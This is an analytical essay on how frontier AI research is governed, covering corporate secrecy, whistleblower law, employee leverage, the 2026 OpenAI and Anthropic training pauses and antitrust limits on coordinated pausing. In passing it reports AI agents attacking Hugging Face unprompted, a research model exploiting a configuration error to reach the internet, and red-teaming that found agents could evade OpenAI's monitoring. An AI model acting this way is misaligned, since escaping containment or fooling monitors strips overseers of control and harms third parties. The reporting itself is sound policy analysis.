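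Computing power is almost as concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that companies' share of the performance of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the overall distribution is representative. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, and the leading public ones 1.9 times. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow about eightfold in six years.

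| | Companies | Universities and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 87 of 95 | 1, from academia |
| AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | About 80% | Under 20% |
| US money for AI | $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 | $20.4 billion of federal contracts and grants in 2013–2024 |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 | 63% | 32% to academia |
| AI papers, 2024 | 11.5% | 68% from academia, 12% from government |

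The two sums measure different things, since private investment also pays for sales staff and buildings. But the private figure for one year is still 14 times the public figure for twelve years.

The best-known account of how this happened is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, summarised in Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 20% in the early 2000s to about 70% by 2020. Drug research is split more evenly, with universities looking for targets at reasonable cost and companies paying for clinical trials. Thompson argued that AI does not divide this way, because each new version of a system like ChatGPT builds on the whole existing model. The company owns that model, so academics need its permission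 to work on it.

Universities have recently regained some of their share of new PhDs. Industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. The number of new PhDs then grew by 22% in two years, and Stanford HAI found that all the growth went to academia. Companies therefore hired about as many people as before, which would lower their share to 63%. They still attract the researchers whose opinions might have counted most among their peers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 model of career moves, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

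### Results that never reach an editor

A biologist needs a journal to establish that they made a discovery first, but an AI company can do so by releasing a model, which customers and rivals can try the same day. The company doesn't have to explain how it made the model, and companies explain less each year. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of some of their largest models. A journal editor could insist on these details, but only if the company wanted to publish there.

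The number of industry's own papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The count seems to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, so it exaggerates the decline. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, and his team identified 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of $1 billion by 2025. More than half had no paper or preprint with a company researcher as first or last author, according to an article in *Science* that Roughly Daily quotes.

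A conference that adopted a rule companies disliked would risk losing some of its most prominent papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes companies as over-represented at major conferences, and reports that research with industrial authors increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods.

Secrecy is fairly new to the big laboratories. Semafor reported that for a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, leading firms began asking staff to keep results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing.

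The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former scientists there told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that the vetting of papers had become stricter. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story, mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the scientists could not imagine the company now releasing the papers Google researchers published in 2017 on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

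A six-month embargo may slow the race a little, since rivals learn of new methods later. But the researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Other laboratories need to know about such flaws to guard against them. Under such an embargo, Boyer could not have told the 1973 Gordon Conference about the work that led to the moratorium.

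Instead of papers, companies publish safety reports on their models, known as model cards or system cards. Google had promised governments that it would do so, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. A spokesperson said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune (2025) found that none had appeared. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the accompanying report. A scientist who delays a paper may lose credit for a discovery, but a company can start selling a product before its safety report appears.

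*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a test of accountability from political theory. An organisation is accountable only if somebody can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. An editor and two reviewers can, within limits, do all three to an author, but readers of a model card can only see what the company does, and only as far as the company allows.

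Scientists at companies still want to publish, so the old norm keeps some force. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind lost ground in competing for staff at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and that analysts at Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, think the rules may have weakened one of its attractions. But 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are also secretive about their best models, so a wish to publish was probably not the main reason they left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structure, was among those who chose Anthropic. A Fortune columnist who had interviewed Jumper several times guessed that he saw a better scientific opportunity there.

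### Who could play NIH's part

NIH could bind biologists because they needed its money. Public research funders have no such power over frontier AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about two and a half times what the US government spent on all AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Grant conditions could still restrain universities, but universities do not train frontier models.

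AI companies need investors' money, and investors could make it conditional on safety measures. They have some reason to, since a catastrophe or a wave of lawsuits could destroy the value of their shares. But they face the same temptation as the companies, because they profit if their own company gets ahead. Martin, a former US Treasury official, noted in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that week after the heads of leading companies called for slower development. Martin thought the likely market reaction gave even executives who sincerely wanted to slow down a strong incentive not to. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, but that was the company's own choice. No major investor is publicly known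 to have withheld money from a frontier company for breaking a safety rule.

Cloud providers have more power over AI developers than journals or funders do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, their cloud partners hold virtually all of their capacity. A provider could therefore stop a training run in progress.

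Cloud providers are unlikely to cut off an AI developer on safety grounds. They earn more when their customers train more. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so they would be hurting their own investments. Google competes with Anthropic as well, and few people would believe it had cut off a rival for safety reasons. A developer that lost one supplier could turn to another, since most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Replacing a large supplier would take time, though. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and nobody keeps that many idle. Google and Meta own their chips, so no cloud provider could refuse them.

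Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computers, once had something close to a funder's review of its work. A joint safety board was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

Large customers can also set conditions, and in the clearest example the customer pushed a developer to drop restrictions rather than adopt them. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only developer whose models the US military could use in its classified systems. Its contract terms ruled out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons of the current generation. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on using any supplier's models for "all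 lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its models, and the defence secretary announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for firms suspected of working with foreign adversaries.

The penalty resembled NIH's, because a dispute over one contract put Anthropic's business with the whole government at risk. The Pentagon used this pressure to remove a limit, whereas NIH had used it to make scientists more careful. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, but most university biologists in 1976 could not have refused NIH's conditions. A government that wanted AI companies to take more care could attach similar conditions to its contracts, but a company that disliked them could sell elsewhere.

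### Leaving, speaking and being dismissed

Academic scientists can criticise a rival laboratory without asking their employer. The researchers who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them, and increasingly speak for those companies in public. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of the witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%.

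Employees who object can still resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger echoed the warning while still leading alignment science at Anthropic, so at least one company tolerated a good deal of public alarm from a senior employee. Martin lists these warnings and the hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents that summer among the reasons that an argument between specialists became a national one. Within days of Coxon's warning, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

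By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). Robinson's resignation bears directly on the model cards because he had been in charge of what the public learned about OpenAI's risks.

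On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough people followed this advice, companies would lose skills they cannot easily replace, and outsiders would gain critics who know how the work is done. But the departures could also leave the companies less cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a training run they thought reckless. If 200 of them resign, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 12.5%. Mass resignation works best when it happens quickly and at every company, whereas gradual departures mostly remove the people who would have objected.

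The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

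Outsiders cannot settle this because the messages and policies are internal to the company. Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Academic scientists can fear their superiors too. Pollack and Sambrook did not send their 1971 letter because they feared Watson. But Watson could not stop scientists at other institutions from discussing the same experiments, which anybody in the field could understand. Employees dismissed from a frontier company lose access to the models they are worried about.

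Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

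In 1980, rumours about Martin Cline reached NIH, which funded his research. The worries about AI in 2026 reached a news outlet instead. Colleagues elsewhere could not examine the models, and there was no funder to receive the information.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against some of these employees if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Staff may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and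 update them monthly on what the company has done about their reports.

The act has large gaps. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among those staff may report to. Researchers also disagree so much about the dangers of AI that an employee may struggle to show reasonable grounds for thinking a particular model could cause a catastrophe.

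European protection is wider in some respects. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities failed to respond. But it applies only to breaches of the law, so it does not cover an employee who reports that a lawful training run is reckless.

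These laws make it safer to report a danger to an authority. They do not let a researcher veto a project, and a report matters only if the authority has some power over the company.

### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Several rich companies will compete to hire frontier AI researchers, an advantage that biologists in the 1970s lacked. An employer therefore has to take their objections seriously, and the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included some of the hardest to replace.

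The same competition limits what researchers can achieve by leaving. Three rivals hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year that Zeki examined. Researchers who move from one frontier company to another may punish the company they leave, but they carry on the work at the new one. To slow the whole field, they would have to stop doing this kind of work or act together at several companies.

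The strongest demonstration of employees' power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The company could not have survived without them. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left. Researchers with bargaining power will not necessarily use it for caution. OpenAI's staff used theirs to overrule the body that was meant to put the company's mission before its profits, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk.

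OpenAI backed down again in May 2024. It had told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign. After Vox reported on the papers, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. The change mattered for later dissent because a researcher like Robinson could speak more freely after leaving. However, OpenAI gave up little, and it acted as much because of embarrassing publicity as because of its staff.

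Employees have had less success when their demands would have cost the company more. Google returned to military work after withdrawing from Project Maven. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. *Time* reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology.

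There is no publicly known case of employees stopping a frontier company from training a model. The closest they have come is influencing how a company releases one. That concession matters less now that companies do some of their most worrying work with unreleased models.

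## Whether AI companies have restrained themselves, and whether the law lets them do it together

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their training in 2026, but neither did so under an agreement with a rival. Several companies' leaders said they wanted to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid it.

### From a promise to a conditional offer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them, even if it had to pause alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise and made its strictest measures depend on what other developers did. It justified the change with a moderate form of the inevitability argument.

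In June the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point but was already speeding up AI research. It also wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as its leading rivals could be shown to be doing so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

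A joint pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

"We expect that we would" is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody meets the offer's conditions. But Anthropic can cancel its own training runs, unlike most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

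### Amodei's plan and the first replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its own next generation, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. The other was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

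Amodei thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
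- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging", Amodei wrote, and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about joining rivals in a voluntary pause. After it appeared, he said that shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, and Demis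 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded favourably.

The leaders of four rival companies therefore supported a slower pace in principle. They did not publish a threshold, a starting date or a kind of training run that all of them would give up, so their colleagues had nothing as definite as the two types of experiment that biologists named in 1974.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to go public, and that it would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally.

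### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's halts began before Amodei's essay, in response to particular problems. After the Hugging Face incident, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case.

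The next halt concerned Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

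Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets such thresholds, required the company to slow down. A rule the company had written for itself therefore did affect its research. But OpenAI also measured the model, decided which safeguards were enough and could rewrite the framework.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Smaller runs continued, as did the Astra training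 that met the new requirements.

These changes took OpenAI time, and it estimated that monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For the most serious alerts, staff had 30 minutes to establish that nothing was wrong. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

The effect on sales was harder to see. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra, five weeks after announcing the halt. Siddiqui reported that heavy use of the model had left the company short of computing power, so it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by agreeing to a pause, but the shortage does not prove that Altman's concern was insincere.

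Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. By one count this pause lasted 11 days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart only on 24 October, so some of the work may have stopped for longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

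### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though the delay did not follow an accident. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which dates the delay "from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

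According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company would wait longer if it needed to. Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait between training any model that advanced the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during that time, so the rule would slow self-improvement a little without stopping it.

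The delay did not affect models Anthropic had already trained. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Its shares began trading that month, less than two weeks before Amodei revealed the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial compared with a rival's lead, but less so compared with the speed of the technology. Felstead cites a finding by METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so a delay that held back all progress for that time would postpone growth by a factor of

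2^(1.4/4) ≈ 1.27,

or about 27%. A full year would postpone an eightfold increase. The real effect of Anthropic's delay is probably smaller than 27%, since the company can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger.

### Who could check

Nobody inspected laboratories during the 1974 moratorium, but a biologist who broke it would have had to publish the work to get credit, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can train a model in secret and use it internally, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company when it says it has stopped.

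OpenAI announced its own pauses, and no outsider is publicly known to have confirmed when they began and ended. Two outside researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, did spend three weeks testing a related safeguard, the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that an agent could evade the system in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's August post had listed frontier reinforcement learning runs among the work its monitoring had focused on. The two accounts may refer to different runs or dates, but the public learned of the gap because OpenAI had given the testers access.

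Anthropic's embedded evaluators are meant to provide this kind of check continuously. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment in September, and the evaluators had started work by the end of November. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They would be well placed to notice if the delayed run started early. They would also depend less on what employees dare to tell them, which matters after OpenAI's October dismissals.

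Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but Anthropic invited its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. The September White House accord encouraged other companies to take similar steps but set no penalties for those that do not.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The university biologists who put off experiments in 1974 were not keeping a product from customers, so they took little legal risk. Frontier AI companies sell competing products, and an agreement not to train better models would be an agreement not to improve those products.

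Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Felstead, who works on competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se. A coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

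Safety might not be an acceptable excuse even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not customers. But companies cannot count on that, and even a successful defence could take years.

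Anyone harmed by an agreement that violates the Sherman Act can claim three times their loss. If a court found that a pause had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, to use invented numbers, the companies would owe $600 million rather than $200 million. In the 1970s NIH could punish biologists who went ahead with forbidden experiments. AI companies, by contrast, risk penalties under the Sherman Act if they agree to hold back, and the Act has no penalty for a company that races ahead.

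### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most detailed scheme for a coordinated pause is one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one company found that its model could shut down power grids, for example, it would stop working on the model and notify the other companies, which would stop work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the danger and look for safeguards, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

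The legal risk depends on what makes the other companies stop. Alaga and Schuett described four possibilities:

- **Public pressure.** Each company decides for itself. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because there is no agreement, but a company that chose to carry on would face only criticism.
- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to pause. This is much more reliable, and much more likely to be illegal per se.
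- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- **A legal requirement.** A statute obliges every developer to run the tests and to pause when a model fails. Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, so most of the legal problem disappears. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress will adopt it soon.

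Under the second and third versions, the features that make a pause credible also make it easier to attack in court. To trust one another, companies need firm commitments, prompt notice, inspections and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff could use each to help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

### Four subscribers go to court

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in Northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this made the users' subscriptions less valuable.

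The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, picks out two. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, which is legal permission for an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs could argue that Amodei knew of the legal risk and that Altman was willing to take it.

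The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any other agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would be unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone is not enough to suggest one. The companies' behaviour was not very similar. OpenAI's first halts came before the essay and followed its own incident and test results, while Anthropic's delay began in November and had a different purpose. The companies' best defence may be that each acted alone, which is also a good reason to doubt that they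 have restrained one another.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A conditional pause depends on executives saying what they would do if a rival paused, and they have a reason to say less about that if they know a court may read their public statements.

### The waiver

The US administration has refused to grant the companies an antitrust waiver. This fits the Treasury's position that China would not pause.

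A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would have given limited protection anyway, because it would not have stopped four subscribers from suing. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also bring cases whatever federal officials decide. Congress could protect the companies from all of these claims. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, but the administration must be willing to use it.

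Officials could also clarify the existing rules. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, asked for comments on how to treat collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI companies. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration in AI can be good for competition, and that officials should ask whether an arrangement is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing safety research would probably pass that test, but an agreement to stop training might well fail it, since the purpose of a pause is to restrict output.

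Biotechnology companies that voluntarily followed NIH's rules could do so without promising their competitors anything, because NIH had already published a standard. AI companies could do the same if a public body with comparable authority wrote a standard that covered the pace of development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, but a standard written by one competitor is harder for the others to accept.

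### Objections from both sides

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, were among the critics of the plan to slow down together. Their opposition matters because a pause needs the support of every company that could take advantage of it. Meta owns its computing power and was not one of the four companies in the lawsuit.

Advocates of strict antitrust enforcement worry more generally that companies will use safety as an excuse to divide up a market. They have grounds to worry about the AI industry, since so few companies control the leading models and the computers that run them. Felstead accepts this and opposes any general exemption for AI companies. He wants a narrow exception for safety, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

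Whether a pause would protect the leading companies from competition depends on its design. If it stopped only the training of models more capable than any yet built, smaller developers could keep catching up, and competition might even increase. If it required everyone to pay for evaluators and expensive security, smaller companies would suffer most. The first design addresses the charge that the leaders want to keep others out, but they would also have the most to lose from it, so their willingness to accept it is a useful test of how serious their offers are.

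Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. This is hard to reconcile with the June essay in which his company, Anthropic, said it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. He may have meant a halt that China did not join, whereas the June offer required laboratories in several countries to stop together.

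In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) called the second essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. This plan allows for the possibility that the inevitability argument is right, but would test it by showing whether China was willing to stop.

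### Moratorium, accident response or strategy

The 2026 slowdowns resemble the 1974 moratorium less than the companies' language about pacing suggests.

| | Moratorium of 1974 | OpenAI's halts | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible hazard | Two security failures and a worrying test result | A possible hazard |
| Who stopped | Scientists in many laboratories | One company | One company |
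| Length | About seven months | Mostly days or weeks | At least six weeks |
| What would end it | A review by an international meeting | Security that satisfied OpenAI | Security and alignment that satisfied Anthropic |
| Who could notice a breach | Colleagues, mainly through published work | Mainly OpenAI's staff | Staff and embedded evaluators |

Most of OpenAI's halts were responses to accidents, like an airline grounding its aircraft after a crash until it finds the fault. Such halts are responsible, but they are not decisions to do less of the work. The Astra halt went further, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had done any harm. But the company resumed the work as soon as its own requirements allowed and released the product within weeks.

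The closest parallel to Anthropic's delay is Berg's decision in 1971 to put off his own experiment. In both cases one laboratory held back before anything had gone wrong, because those in charge were not sure that going ahead was safe. Colleagues had to persuade Berg, while Anthropic says it acted to meet a higher standard of its own. Berg's restraint became a moratorium only three years later, after other scientists agreed to hold back too. Anthropic's rivals had not announced matching delays by early December, but they'd had less than a week to respond.

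Commercial strategy probably explains part of this too. A reputation for caution helps a company recruit, reassure large customers and influence future laws. Amodei wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this effect but finds Anthropic's record mixed, since the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes does not.

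The timing of the announcement does not settle Anthropic's motives. A company that wanted to use the delay to attract investors would have announced it before selling shares, but one that feared their reaction had a reason to wait. Better evidence is a move that Roger Dearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post: Anthropic was also shifting a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is expensive and which few customers would notice. But Anthropic had just released new models, so a short delay would hurt it less than it would hurt a company that was falling behind.

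A company's caution can be real even if the company benefits from it. But outsiders have seen these companies hold back only when they gave up fairly little by doing so, for weeks at a time and with new products already on the way. The biologists also gave up fairly little in the seven months they held back.

These events count against the absolute form of the inevitability argument, because one company's caution can prevent some of the accidents it would otherwise have caused. Better security at Anthropic makes it less likely that somebody will steal its next model, whatever OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory does. OpenAI's stricter isolation of its agents protects the next company those agents might have attacked.

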